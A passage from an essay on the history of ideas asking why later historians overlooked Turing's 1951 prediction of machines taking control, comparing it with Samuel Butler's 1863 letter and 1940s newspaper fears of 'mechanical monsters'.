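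Butler is a useful comparison because nobody had to search an archive for his work. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, posted in January 2025, reports that his 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines" had become popular again on social media. Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had drawn attention to the letter, in which Butler wrote, "We are ourselves creating our own successors". The letter had been available for generations and found new readers because of a new concern. It had not been forgotten in the meantime, though, since Dyson named a book after it in 1997.

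The hindsight explanation is wrong if it implies that people in Turing's day did not worry about machines taking control. Proudfoot and the Oxford University Press essay both quote 1940s newspapers that were full of this worry. One warned that "the controlled monster" could become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". Another imagined humans dying as victims of "their own brain products". When the public first saw a pilot version of the computer Turing had designed, the press found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. The neurologist and robot builder William Grey Walter said in 1948 that there was "something sinister" about the new mechanical monsters.

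Turing's listeners in 1951 had therefore heard of machines taking over, but they had rarely heard a leading designer of computers say that it was probable. Newspaper alarm may even have made the prediction less interesting to later scholars, who could have thought it merely repeated the popular press. Copeland's phrase "comic-strip stuff" is close to that reaction, and in his case the explanations from hindsight and humour are hard to separate.

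The hindsight explanation fits the earliest authors best. In 1979 or 1983 few readers would have asked a historian where the fear of superhuman machines came from, so McCorduck and Hodges can't be blamed for not answering. The explanation fits Nilsson much less well. By 2009 he considered the question important enough to trace the idea back through Kurzweil, Vinge and Schwartz to Good in 1965, but he did not go back another fourteen years to Turing.
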